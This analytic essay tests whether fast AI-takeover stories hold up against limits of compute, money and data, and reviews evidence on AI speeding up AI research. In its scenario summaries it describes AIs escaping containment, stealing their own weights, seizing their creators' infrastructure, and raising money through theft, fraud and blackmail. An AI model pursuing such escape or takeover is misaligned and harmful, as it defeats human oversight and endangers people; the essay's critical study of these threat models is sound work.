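# Could an AI gain power as fast as takeover stories say? Tests against computing power, data and money

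## What do fast-takeover stories assume about computing power, data and money?

A takeover scenario is a step-by-step story of how an AI system, or people using one, could take control of the world. Writers on AI risk have published such stories as warnings, forecasts and openings to longer arguments. Many depend on a fast takeoff, which is a rise from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond any human within days, weeks or months. The speed matters because if a system took ten years to outgrow its makers, competitors could catch up, governments could act and engineers could find its faults. If it took only a weekend, hardly anyone outside the organization that built it would know in time to respond.

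The idea goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good, who in 1965 defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design one better still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it was docile enough to tell people how to control it. The physicist Max Tegmark quotes the passage in *The Last Invention of Man*, an excerpt in Nautilus from his book *Life 3.0* (2017).

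Good's argument implies that machines would become more capable, but it is compatible with very different speeds. Suppose a machine redesigns itself nine times and the first redesign takes an hour. If each redesign takes half as long as the one before, all nine take less than two hours. If each takes twice as long as the one before, because the easiest improvements were made first, the nine take 511 hours, or about three weeks, and the next nine take about thirty years.

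Which of these happens depends partly on how much compute, data and money the AI has. Compute is the processing power that trains or runs AI. Engineers measure it in FLOP (single arithmetic operations) or in chip-hours. Training builds a model by repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers against a large stock of data. Inference is running the finished model. *AI 2027*, a 2025 forecast in story form by Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors, puts the training of OpenAI's GPT-4 at 2 × 10^25 FLOP. In *Compute Forecast*, Dean (2025), one of the five, rates the H100, the standard Nvidia AI chip of 2024, at 10^15 operations a second and expects a training run to use about 40 percent of that. At that rate, a single H100 would need some 1,600 years to train GPT-4, and ten thousand of them would need about two months. Producing one answer takes far less compute than training, but the total rises with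 every copy of the model that runs.

### The Omega Team's ledger

Tegmark's story is unusually easy to check because he gives a time or a price for nearly every early step. In the story, a secret group inside a technology company, the Omega Team, has built an AI nicknamed Prometheus. It is weak in many areas, including social skills, but very strong at programming AI systems. Tegmark assumes that this one skill is enough to start with and that the rest will follow, whereas Good assumed a machine that beats people at everything. The first income comes from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for microtasks, which are small jobs such as labelling an image. The ledger below lists the steps given in the Nautilus text.

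| When | What happens | Money |
|---|---|---|
| The months before | The team opens thousands of Mechanical Turk accounts in false names and sets up shell companies | No figure |
| Friday, 9 a.m. | Launch: Prometheus programs AI slightly worse than the team does, but vastly faster | No figure |
| Friday, 10 a.m. | Version 2.0, slightly better | No figure |
| Friday, 2 p.m. | Version 5.0 far exceeds the team's performance benchmarks | No figure |
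| Friday, nightfall | Version 10.0 can do about half of the microtask categories | Over $2 back for each $1 of rented cloud computing |
| Saturday and Sunday | The team puts each payment into more cloud computing | Doubles every eight hours, then levels off near $1 million a day |
| Sunday night | Prometheus finishes its first animated film | Most of that day's $1 million |
| The next Friday | A streaming site opens with three series of three episodes | 49 cents an episode, the first one free |
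| Within a month of the opening | Dozens of series, in all major languages | $10 million a day |
| After three months | The site begins to rival the largest media companies | Over $100 million a day |
| Around the same time | Engineers start to build data centres for the shell companies | No figure |
| Within two years | The team's engineers make better computer hardware than the world has known | No figure |

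Tegmark's figures are consistent with one another. Doubling every eight hours is growth of 9 percent an hour, or a factor of eight each day, as he writes. He doesn't say how much money the Omegas started with, but his figures imply roughly $21,000 on Friday night. A profit of $1 million a day is about $333,000 in each eight-hour cycle, and the four cycles between Friday evening and early Sunday multiply a sum by sixteen. A technology company could easily afford $21,000, so starting capital is no obstacle in this story. The plan depends on whether enough of these tasks exist and whether anyone notices who is doing them.

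The doubling also stops early. By Sunday, the supply of tasks and the team's wish to stay unnoticed limit its microtask income, which is flat from then on. The media business grows tenfold between its first month and its third, doubling about every 18 days, more than fifty times slower than the weekend's pace. Its growth now depends on how many episodes customers buy. At 49 cents each, it must sell over 200 million episodes a day to bring in $100 million.

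Hardware takes even longer, up to two years, because human engineers have to learn the next steps that Prometheus has already worked out and then build the machines. The team spends a similar time building trust in its news channels before using them to persuade anyone. Election victories and a de facto world government come later still, at dates Tegmark does not give. So even in the best-known story of a fast takeoff, the takeover takes years, although the intelligence explosion takes about a day.

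The Omegas could have moved faster. They first planned to sell computer games, expecting $1 million of cloud computing to bring in $250 million within a week. A security specialist talked the others out of it, because a game needs full access to the player's computer and Prometheus might use the game's code to escape. The Omegas keep the main system off the internet throughout, and they run its microtask programs inside sealed virtual machines that pass one file in and one file out. They are people using an AI to take over, and keeping control of it reduces their income. An AI acting for itself would have no reason to accept that loss, though it would also lack the team's bank accounts and offices.

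In Tegmark's story, the team already has a lot before 9 a.m. on Friday. It has a custom-built computer cluster in a guarded room, of unstated size and cost, and a parent company that funds the project from its other products. It has handpicked researchers, the false accounts, and a website, marketing plan and press releases ready for the media launch. Above all, it has an AI that already programs AI almost as well as its makers do, an ability that would take most of the history of the field to reach.

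Prometheus also gets its data for free. The cluster holds a local copy of much of the web, including Wikipedia, Twitter, the Library of Congress and part of YouTube, and Prometheus learns film-making from a few hundred films, taking about a minute on each. A critical reviewer of the book in New Left Review objected that many researchers would doubt whether a bodiless machine could learn about the world from Wikipedia and Twitter. Language models have since weakened that objection by learning a great deal from text alone. The reviewer also complained that Tegmark has no time for the engineer's practical difficulties in building a superintelligence. That complaint has held up better, and Tegmark's failure to give the size of the cluster is a good example of the problem.

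### Three later scenarios

Stories written since large language models arrived cover chips in more depth than earlier ones. Kokotajlo and his co-authors follow a fictional company, OpenBrain, which uses its own AI to speed up AI research. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Nate Soares, its president, tell the story of an AI named Sable in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), and SuperSummary's study guide of the same title summarizes the plot chapter by chapter. The third story, *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 years* (2025), is by Joshua Clymer, a safety researcher at Redwood Research. In it, an AI called U3 gains covert control of its creators' infrastructure and then spreads.

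| Scenario | Hardware | Speed | Income |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2027 | The largest data centres ever built, drawing 6 gigawatts in 2026 | From research engineer to better than all humans at everything during 2027 | Sales of $35 billion in 2026 |
| Sable (SuperSummary) | 200,000 GPUs (AI chips) for 16 hours; after the escape, 2,000 GPUs | Theft of its own weights soon after release; runaway self-improvement after three years | Cryptocurrency theft, fraud, blackmail, scams, freelance work |
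| U3 (Clymer) | Its creators' computers, then rogue networks and hidden industrial bases | Two years | Control of what its creators own takes the place of earnings |

All of the stories, Tegmark's included, begin inside a rich laboratory. Sable comes closest to starting poor, because after its escape it has to start again with 2,000 GPUs. That is one percent of the 200,000 on which it first ran, and they would need 67 days to repeat that 16-hour night. Even so, corporate customers are running other copies of Sable at their own expense, and after Sable releases a cancer-causing virus, the world devotes every GPU it has to Sable's smaller sibling in the hope of finding cures. Kokotajlo, in a comment on the AI Futures Project's blog, expected strong returns to scale and thought that small outfits would find it really hard to compete with giant data centres. If he is right, an AI that starts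 poor must steal or borrow a rich laboratory's resources before it can compete with one.

The money comes from different sources in each story. Sable mostly steals it. OpenBrain sells AI to customers and raises the rest from investors; in 2026 its compute costs $40 billion, more than its $35 billion of revenue. (Dean gives $45 billion for the same year and $140 billion for 2027, so the forecast's figures don't fully agree.) By their third month in the media business, the Omegas are taking in money at a rate of $36.5 billion a year, about what OpenBrain, the leading company in its field, earns in all of 2026.

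The later forecast also assumes that getting training data takes money and computing power. OpenBrain pays billions of dollars to people who record themselves solving long tasks, and Dean assumes the leading company uses a fifth or more of its computing power to generate artificial training data. Tegmark's team puts no money or computing power into either.

The stories differ most on how much progress AI labour produces. Prometheus does thousands of person-years of work on its first redesign in an hour. Even one thousand person-years, at 2,000 working hours each, would equal an hour's work by two million people. In March 2027, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, which AI 2027 equates with 50,000 of the best human coders working at thirty times human speed, or 1.5 million at normal speed. The two workforces are about the same size, and OpenBrain's is more skilled. Yet Prometheus produces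 a new version of itself roughly every hour, while OpenBrain's algorithmic progress is only four times as fast as it would be without AI, so a year's progress takes three months. AI 2027 attributes the low figure to bottlenecks and diminishing returns on coding labour.

In Dean's table, OpenBrain's explosion comes in 2027. The multiplier on its research speed rises from 4 in the first quarter to 10, 50 and then 2,000 in the last quarter, as the AI goes from superhuman coder to superhuman researcher to superintelligence. By then the company has computing power equivalent to 15 million H100s. The multiplier compares OpenBrain's speed with that of a company that has no AI help. A high multiplier need not last. If ordinary research would hit its limits after five to ten years, research at a hundred times the speed would hit them in 18 to 37 days.

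The Sable story includes an assumption that the others don't. *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, AI in Context's notes for a video retelling, quotes the book on a "parallel scaling law", under which Sable thinks better the more machines it runs on at once, like 200,000 brains that share their memories. Scott Alexander, who worked on the OpenBrain story, objected in Astral Codex Ten that this assumption is extra and unjustified, and that it moves the plot from many AIs improving over years to a single AI that turns dangerous at one moment. AI in Context dropped the assumption, ran Sable as many separate copies and kept the takeover, which shows that the plot works without parallel scaling. The retelling doesn't show that the danger would still arise overnight, so Alexander's objection holds on that point.

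### Putting a number on each step

Testing these stories means turning each claim into a quantity. For example, if every new version of Prometheus on Friday needed a training run as large as GPT-4's, producing one version an hour would keep about 14 million H100s busy. Dean estimated the world's stock in March 2025 at the equivalent of 10 million H100s. So either Prometheus rewrites its code and keeps most of what it has learned, or it trains far more efficiently than GPT-4 did. Both are conceivable, and both can be tested against evidence about how much a model can gain without fresh training and how quickly training efficiency rises.

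The next step is to compare the quantity with a real limit, such as how much customers spend on microtasks, how many chips factories deliver, or how much text people have written. These limits can change, so the date of a figure matters as much as its size.

A plan that needs several inputs can move only as fast as the scarcest one allows. That input is its binding constraint. In Dean's forecast, for example, the leading company by late 2027 gives only 6 percent of its compute to running AI researchers and 35 percent to their experiments. Running more researchers would take chips away from the experiments. Dean calls this allocation a best guess, but the same tradeoff would hold with quite different percentages. In Tegmark's story the binding constraint changes over time. It is the computing cluster on Friday and the supply of microtasks on Sunday, then the number of paying viewers, and then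 the engineers, who must learn to build what Prometheus has designed.

The last question is what happens to the plot if a step runs slower than written. A slow step does little harm if the story has another way round it, but it stops the plot if everything later has to wait for it. If the microtask income were a tenth as large, the first film would cost about ten days' profit instead of one, which would hardly matter to the Omegas. They wanted that income to avoid asking the company's finance chief for cash, and if it failed they could still ask him and lose some secrecy. If the redesigns ran at a tenth of the speed, nine of them would take four days and little would change. At a thousandth of the speed they would take a year. The team's cover story, a weekend retreat, would not explain an absence that long to their families, and rival laboratories would be working all that year too.

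Yudkowsky and Soares rest their case on general arguments, which they think hold even if the details of Sable's story are wrong. In If Anyone Builds It's *Why did you pick this setup?*, a page on the book's website, they write that each detail in a story about the future is a chance for it to be wrong. Sable takes one route among many, and they think nearly all of the routes end in the same place. The book compares this with playing Stockfish, a chess program. Anyone can predict that it will win, even without being able to predict its moves. They also say the story doesn't show how fast they expect things to go. In If Anyone Builds It's *Why did you have Sable’s expansion phase go that way?*, they explain that they chose an especially slow and comprehensible version. They say the company could have told Sable to improve itself, and the story could have jumped straight to superintelligence.

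They are right about single steps. If Sable cannot earn money as a freelancer, it can steal some, so disproving the freelancing does little to disprove the story. But their answer does not defend the assumption, shared by all the routes, that software can improve enormously on the same hardware. If that assumption is false, ten stories that rely on it all fail. A jump straight to superintelligence relies on it too and only leaves out the intermediate steps. The chess comparison has a gap here, because Stockfish starts each game with as many pieces as its opponent, while an AI on 2,000 stolen GPUs starts with fewer resources than its opponents.

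Kokotajlo and his co-authors rely less on the defence. They call their scenario one of many possible futures, but their stated goal is predictive accuracy, and they made the scenario concrete so that people could later judge who had been right. They have since moved their forecasts later. They also write that the climb, which takes up 2027 in the story, could plausibly go up to five times faster or slower. It could therefore take anywhere from ten weeks to five years, and a five-year climb would not be a fast takeoff.

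## How fast is AI improving, and how much faster do the stories need it to be?

A ten-week climb is 26 times as fast as a five-year climb. Knowing how fast AI is improving now helps narrow that range. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, publishes one of the two main measures of progress, the time horizon. Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on the field, publishes the other, the Epoch Capabilities Index.

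### Measuring AI by the length of its tasks

A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a web page with the latest values, explains the method. METR has more than a hundred tasks with results that a program can check, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It pays professionals with about five years' experience to do them as quickly as they can, and for most tasks it uses the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. An AI agent (a model with tools such as a browser or a command line) then tries every task six times. METR fits a curve to the results to find the task length at which the agent should succeed half the time.

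The curve is p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b), where p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task, h is the 50 percent horizon (the task length at which p is one half) and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If b is 1, the agent reaches 80 percent success only on tasks a quarter as long as h. METR's figures for early 2026 are close to that ratio. The best 50 percent horizon was roughly 17 hours, according to Globaia, a group that charts data on AI, and the best 80 percent horizon was 4 hours, according to the writer Ramez Naam in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*.

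A 17-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about 17 hours, though agents usually finish much sooner. The agent has even odds of success across tasks of that length as a group, but its odds on individual tasks vary. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

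The newsletter Understanding AI gives horizons of 4 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023), 40 minutes for o1 (December 2024), three hours for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). The doubling time depends on the starting year. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced the measure, found a doubling time of about seven months from 2019 onward. Globaia's chart shows 129 days from 2023 onward. In January, METR (2026) put it at 89 days from 2024 onward, before correcting a statistical mistake that affected its measurements.

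METR calls its readings above 16 hours on this set of tasks unreliable. If a model passes nearly every task, a curve can't locate the point where it starts to fail. METR's new assessment, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026), includes much longer tasks, and its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks of about a work week, and that the doubling time is 3.6 months. Those numbers are second-hand, and the lengths of the new tasks are partly estimates.

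### One score from many tests

The Epoch Capabilities Index depends less on any one set of tasks. According to Epoch AI, it combines 41 benchmarks, or standard tests of AI, using a statistical method that school examiners use to compare pupils who sat different papers. Epoch AI estimates a capability for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark, and a model's expected score rises along an S-shaped curve as capability minus difficulty grows. Models tested on several benchmarks link the easy ones to the hard ones, so the scale continues after models get full marks on any single test. Its units are arbitrary, set so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150.

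In Globaia's copy of the data, the best score rises from 122 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. Epoch AI found a steady rise of 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. At that rate, the best score would rise from GPT-5's 150 in August 2025 to about 168 by November 2026. Fable 5.2 is therefore five or six months ahead of the trend, but it is only one model, and Epoch's recalculations can shift scores by a few points.

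According to Epoch AI, the index had already sped up once, in April 2024, from about 8 points a year to about 15. Epoch also fitted several kinds of curve to four measures of progress and checked how well each curve predicted data left out of the fit. Three of the four measures had accelerated, and the best predictor was a pair of straight lines with different slopes. A single change of pace looks more like the effect of one new technique than of a process that feeds on itself, which should keep speeding up. Epoch thinks reasoning models were probably responsible.

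### What a weekend would require

Suppose the best AI's time horizon is 16 hours, the top of METR's reliable range, and a takeover story requires an AI that can do tasks of 2,000 hours, a working year. The second figure is 125 times the first, or about seven doublings. Seven doublings take about 28 months at four months each and about 20 months at 89 days each. To fit into the Omega Team's weekend, each doubling must take about ten hours. Starting from the reported 40-hour work week makes little difference, because between five and six doublings remain. At 3.6 months each, those would take until the summer of 2028.

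| Time allowed for seven doublings | Time for each | Pace compared with one every four months |
|---|---|---|
| Three days (the Omegas' weekend) | 10 hours | About 280 times |
| One month | 4 days | 28 times |
| One year (the climb in AI 2027) | 52 days | 2.3 times |
| Two years (Clymer's U3) | 104 days | 1.2 times |

The slower stories require little more than the present rate of improvement for AI to reach year-long software projects on schedule, but they also require AI to become much more capable than that. A model that completes half of the year-long projects it tries would be extraordinary, but still well short of OpenBrain's superintelligence.

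Even if progress gradually accelerated, the seven doublings would not fit into a weekend. If the first takes four months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, all seven take about eight months. Tegmark's timetable requires the trend to break suddenly on Friday morning.

The calculation also assumes that horizons measure the ability the stories need, and METR warns against reading them that way. Its tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and answers that a program can score, while most jobs require dealing with other people and knowing a project's history. METR compares its horizon to the work of a new hire or an outside contractor, and it found that agents do worse on messier tasks. Paid freelance projects, for example, fit the horizons poorly. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found similar growth but very different horizon levels in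 other kinds of task, including self-driving and using a computer. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

Work that passes an automatic test isn't always good. METR's *Notes*, a list of its informal research, includes a study of code changes that AI agents wrote for a popular benchmark. The software's maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests. In the November assessment, models were asked to design new AI evaluations. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These weaknesses matter for a takeoff because an AI that improves AI has to choose which ideas are worth testing, and nobody can check that choice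 automatically when it is made.

### How much AI already speeds up AI research

A fast takeoff needs AI to do much of the research. Anthropic publishes an index of how much of its own AI research Claude, its AI, does. It divides the work of building its models into 378 kinds of task and has Claude rate how much of each Claude does. Claude "leads" a task when it takes a high-level request and does most of the work, and a person approves the result. Mint's *Anthropic Reveals How Claude Leads 26% Of Its R&D Work* puts the share Claude leads at under 1 percent in February 2026 and 26 percent in August. No task was fully automated. The figures are self-reported, although Anthropic checked Claude's ratings against those of its staff. Claude and a staff member gave the same rating 59 percent of the time, while two staff members rating the same task matched only 35 percent of the time.

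OpenAI's claims are also self-reported. In September 2026 it announced that it had an "automated research intern", its term for a system that does well-defined research tasks lasting a few days under human direction. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports the company's later numbers. Between March and October, the share of tasks that agents finished without human help rose from 23 to 46 percent for two-to-four-hour tasks and from 13 to 35 percent for four-to-eight-hour tasks.

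Staff productivity and code output don't directly measure how fast AI is improving. In informal polls, Anthropic employees put their own productivity at about twelve times what it would be without AI. One reason to discount that number is that faster coding doesn't speed up the rest of a researcher's work. If coding is half of the work and AI makes it twelve times faster, the researcher becomes only 1.8 times faster overall. METR called the poll answers very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). In May, METR (2026) had already criticized an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and its framing. Anthropic also reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argued from standard economic models that this implies each researcher's output more than doubled, if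 the quality of the code held up. Some of his colleagues disagree.

The best evidence comes from a METR team that spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic and reported on 5 November 2026. The team plotted the scores of the company's models, including three unreleased ones, on Anthropic's own version of the capabilities index. The scores rose about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 points a year since then. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the new pace is 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR judged overall that progress had sped up by a factor of about two, but it would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. According to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*, METR credited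 AI with perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration but stressed that this share was uncertain.

The report overtook Anthropic's own assessment within three months. Anthropic has set a threshold at which AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. In August it said that its models had not reached this threshold, according to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI without human help.) The documents that Anthropic publishes with its models then put the speedup at at least 1.5 times with Claude Opus 5.5 and later about 1.7 times with Haiku 5.5, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* by the blogger Zvi. METR's estimate of 1.9 is higher mainly because it includes the newest internal models. Zvi concedes that, with released models alone, one could argue that there was a single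 step up and otherwise no change of pace.

The factor of two is less certain. The index covers only tasks that are easy to check, and METR notes that progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. Adding other companies' models to the trend cuts the factor to 1.4. That figure may be more accurate if Anthropic was simply catching up in 2025, or too low if its rivals had tuned their earlier models to the benchmarks. Outsiders can't settle this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most useful, saying it could help competitors. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that some critics doubt METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs.

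Even so, a real acceleration of 1.3 to 3 times seems more likely than none, and it is big enough to matter for the slower stories. If Anthropic's index converts into horizons as Epoch's does, at about five points per doubling, then a gain of 29 points a year means horizons double every two months. All seven doublings would then take 14 months, which is close to AI 2027's timetable but still well over a hundred times longer than a weekend.

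### The case that the charts mislead

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in September 2026 that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry". Naam sees slower progress in OpenAI's and Google's records of what their researchers ask AI to do. He uses these records to estimate how long a task can be before AI's success rate drops below 80 percent. He gets 16 minutes at OpenAI, after allowing for ambiguous requests and broken tools, and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates from benchmark scores are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. The original AI 2027 forecast was more than a hundred times too high, and he says the gap is growing.

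Part of the gap comes from how the tasks are timed. METR's professionals start each task unfamiliar with it, and Naam notes that an expert in the particular field might be up to ten times faster. The remaining factor of three or four probably reflects the messiness of real work. The gap also depends on the 80 percent success standard. At 50 percent, OpenAI's figures suggest a horizon of two or three hours. Its agents' success on longer tasks nearly tripled in seven months.

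Naam's numbers are also compatible with METR's factor of two. A laboratory can work much faster with agents that fail often, provided its people hand over the right tasks and catch the mistakes. An AI on its own has no one to do that. Naam's figure of minutes is therefore a better guide than METR's figure of hours for Sable, alone on its 2,000 stolen GPUs, whereas the Omegas could check Prometheus's work themselves. Naam also questions the cause of the acceleration, citing the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that greater spending and other inputs explain much of it. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but money also buys experiments, data and staff.

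### AI 2027 against events

Early in 2026 the AI Futures Project compared the measurable quantities in AI 2027, such as benchmark scores, with what had happened, and found progress at roughly 65 to 75 percent of the story's pace. The scenario runs for about 33 months, from its publication in April 2025 to the end of 2027. If the ratio holds, its climax moves to the end of 2028 at 75 percent of the pace, or to the middle of 2029 at 65 percent. The progress the story fits into 2027 would take 16 to 18 months. So a pace of 65 percent would delay the story's events without refuting it.

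The ratio may not hold, since the story's later months depend on how much AI speeds up research, and average progress on benchmarks is weak evidence of that. The forecasters have changed their minds twice. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* presented the scenario in 2025 as roughly an 80th-percentile fast case. That December, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) forecast full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's earlier model, partly because the group now expected less help from AI before then. METR's report came out after that. If AI accounts for 80 percent of a doubling, on a multiplicative scale, AI alone makes progress 2^0.8, or about 1.7, times as fast. The group put that speedup roughly five months ahead of AI 2027. Three months earlier, even its most bullish forecaster had given such a fast pace less than a 4 percent chance.

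All six people who wrote the November update now expect a superhuman AI researcher during 2027 if no one deliberately slows down. Zvi, who also takes short timelines seriously, puts the chance at under 50 percent in *Quickly, There's No Time* and worries that some people are overreacting. They disagree largely about whether the doubling in pace was a single jump or the start of a loop in which each gain speeds up the next, and METR's data fit both. If today's pace holds, 2027 will bring about two years of progress at the old rate. If there is a loop, the AI Futures model gives four to five years' worth, with a small chance of much more.

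## Could an AI speed up its own development without more computers?

Whether the recent jump in pace was the start of a loop depends largely on how quickly improvements become harder to find.

In a software feedback loop, AI systems improve the algorithms, data and training methods used to build AI. The same chips can then run more copies of these systems, or more capable ones, which find the next improvements sooner. Fast-takeover stories depend on this loop because it needs no factories, and an AI can replace its own software far more quickly than anyone can build a data centre.

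*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) illustrates the loop with an imaginary AI that writes research papers. One copy writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double the software's efficiency, so after two months the same hardware can run two copies. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two copies need three months to write them. If the one after that takes 18, four copies need four and a half months. The workforce keeps growing, but progress slows down. If each doubling instead takes only one and a half times as many papers as the last, progress speeds up. The second doubling needs three papers and takes six weeks, and the third takes about five weeks. Later doublings come faster still, and the arithmetic gives infinite progress eight months after the start, though real software would reach some limit before then.

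Which of the two cases applies depends on the returns to research, r. This is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research input (all the research work done so far) doubles. Each doubling of efficiency therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before. If the workforce has also doubled in the meantime, the work takes half as long, so each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before.

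If r is 0.7, each doubling takes 1.35 times as long as the last, so progress slows, though it may still be fast for a while. In an example from Eth and Davidson, the first doubling takes a month and the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, for a thirtyfold improvement in under a year. If r is exactly 1, the pace stays constant. If r is 1.2, each doubling takes 0.89 times as long as the last, and the entire infinite series takes only about nine times as long as the first doubling.

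### A weekend needs a fast start

Tegmark's Omega Team has about three days. The table shows how long the first doubling can take if ten doublings, roughly a thousandfold gain, must fit into 72 hours.

| r | Each doubling, compared with the one before | Ten doublings, compared with the first | Longest first doubling that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 times as long | 53 times as long | 1.3 hours |
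| 1 | The same | 10 times as long | 7 hours |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times as long | 6.3 times as long | 11 hours |
| 2 | 0.71 times as long | 3.3 times as long | 22 hours |
| 3.6 | 0.61 times as long | 2.5 times as long | 29 hours |

However large r is, each doubling takes at least half as long as the one before, because the workforce has only doubled. Ten doublings therefore take at least about twice as long as the first, so the first has to finish within a day and a half.

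Tegmark's timetable hardly relies on acceleration. Prometheus finishes its first redesign in an hour and the next three in four hours, so the versions arrive at a fairly even pace. But the story does assume that the first redesign takes only an hour. Eth and Davidson estimate that software efficiency currently takes about six months to double, and a later estimate is four and a half months.

A sudden gain in research labour could shorten that. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate how many AI researchers a leading company could run today if the AI were good enough. OpenAI's chips can generate around 10^13 tokens (pieces of words) a day, and an AI agent uses about 500,000 tokens on a research task that allows it up to eight hours, so the chips could run 20 million researchers. Chan and colleagues allow for this figure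 being ten times too high or too low, and they assume that an expert-level AI would need no more computing than present ones. But Eth and Davidson point out that the first AI to match human experts might need thousands of seconds of computing to do what an expert does in one second. Ten million copies would then do the work of a few thousand people.

Adding researchers doesn't speed up research in proportion. In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Thomas Houlden imagine replacing every researcher at an AI company with 30 equally able AIs, each thinking 30 times as fast. Under their simple economic formula, this 900-fold increase in research labour makes research only 15 times as fast. Having 30 times as many researchers multiplies the pace by 2.8, partly because they duplicate one another's work, and thinking 30 times as fast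 multiplies it by 5.5. Both factors are low because the experiments still have to share the same chips. When asked how fast overall AI progress would then be, five AI researchers guessed between 2 and 20 times as fast.

Davidson and Houlden estimate that full automation would make software progress 2 to 32 times faster, with a median of 8. They put the recent doubling time at three months, where a doubling is any improvement worth as much as having twice as many copies of the AI. At the median, the first doubling after full automation would take 11 days. At the top of their range it would take a little under three days, so the Omegas' whole weekend would allow only about one doubling.

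### How high is r?

Researchers can estimate r before any AI does the research by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast the number of people improving it has grown. The best data come from image recognition. Epoch AI found that training efficiency doubled about 1.4 times for each doubling of the number of researchers, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. Eth and Davidson also list Epoch's central estimates for other fields: 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the amount of data that game-playing AI needs, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles known as satisfiability problems. They think these fields are weaker evidence about frontier AI than image recognition is.

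None of these numbers measures exactly what matters for the loop. The image-recognition figure measures how efficiently people can train a model, while the size of the AI workforce depends on how efficiently the finished model runs and how capable it is. Davidson and Houlden therefore adjust the 1.4. They double it to 2.8, because more efficient training also allows a more capable model, and raise it to 4 for improvements made after the main training. Then they cut it to 3 because compute for experiments would stop growing, to 1.7 because past researchers kept getting larger computers that made new discoveries possible, and to 1.2 because people will have made the easier discoveries by the time AI takes over the research. These adjustments are so large that the result depends at least as much on judgement as on measurement, and Davidson and Houlden give it a range of 0.4 to 3.6. Eth and Davidson's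 range for fixed hardware is 0.5 to 2.

A newer estimate is slightly higher. Chan and colleagues cite 2025 work by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who found central values between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. The 90 percent intervals are wide, and two of the three include values below 1. From the averages, Chan and colleagues calculate that, if nothing else got in the way, the pace of progress would rise tenfold in about a year and a half after full automation, so that a year's progress at today's pace would take five weeks.

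The calculation assumes that doubling the number of researchers multiplies the pace by 2^1.4, or 2.6, as Ho and Whitfill's averages imply. This is surprising, because most models assume that doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the pace. If the exponent is 0.6, Davidson and Houlden's figure for research labour before any allowance for compute, the same r gives a tenfold pace only after 20 doublings and about three years. Both times would be shorter if the calculation included any initial jump from the 20 million new researchers. So r determines whether progress speeds up, but how soon it does also depends on the exponent, which is no better known.

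A small group of people produced most of these estimates. Davidson co-wrote nearly all the Forethought work, as well as Chan and colleagues' paper, whose other authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. Several of the figures also rely on Epoch's image-recognition data. Agreement among the papers is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among separate teams with separate data would be. An r somewhat above 1 looks more likely than not, but the intervals also include values below 1.

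### How much progress would fit into a year?

Davidson and Houlden put their ranges into a simulation and ran it many times. They report a probability of about 60 percent that the loop fits more than three years of AI progress into one year, and about 20 percent that it fits more than ten. The probabilities of fitting the same amounts of progress into four months are about 40 and 10 percent.

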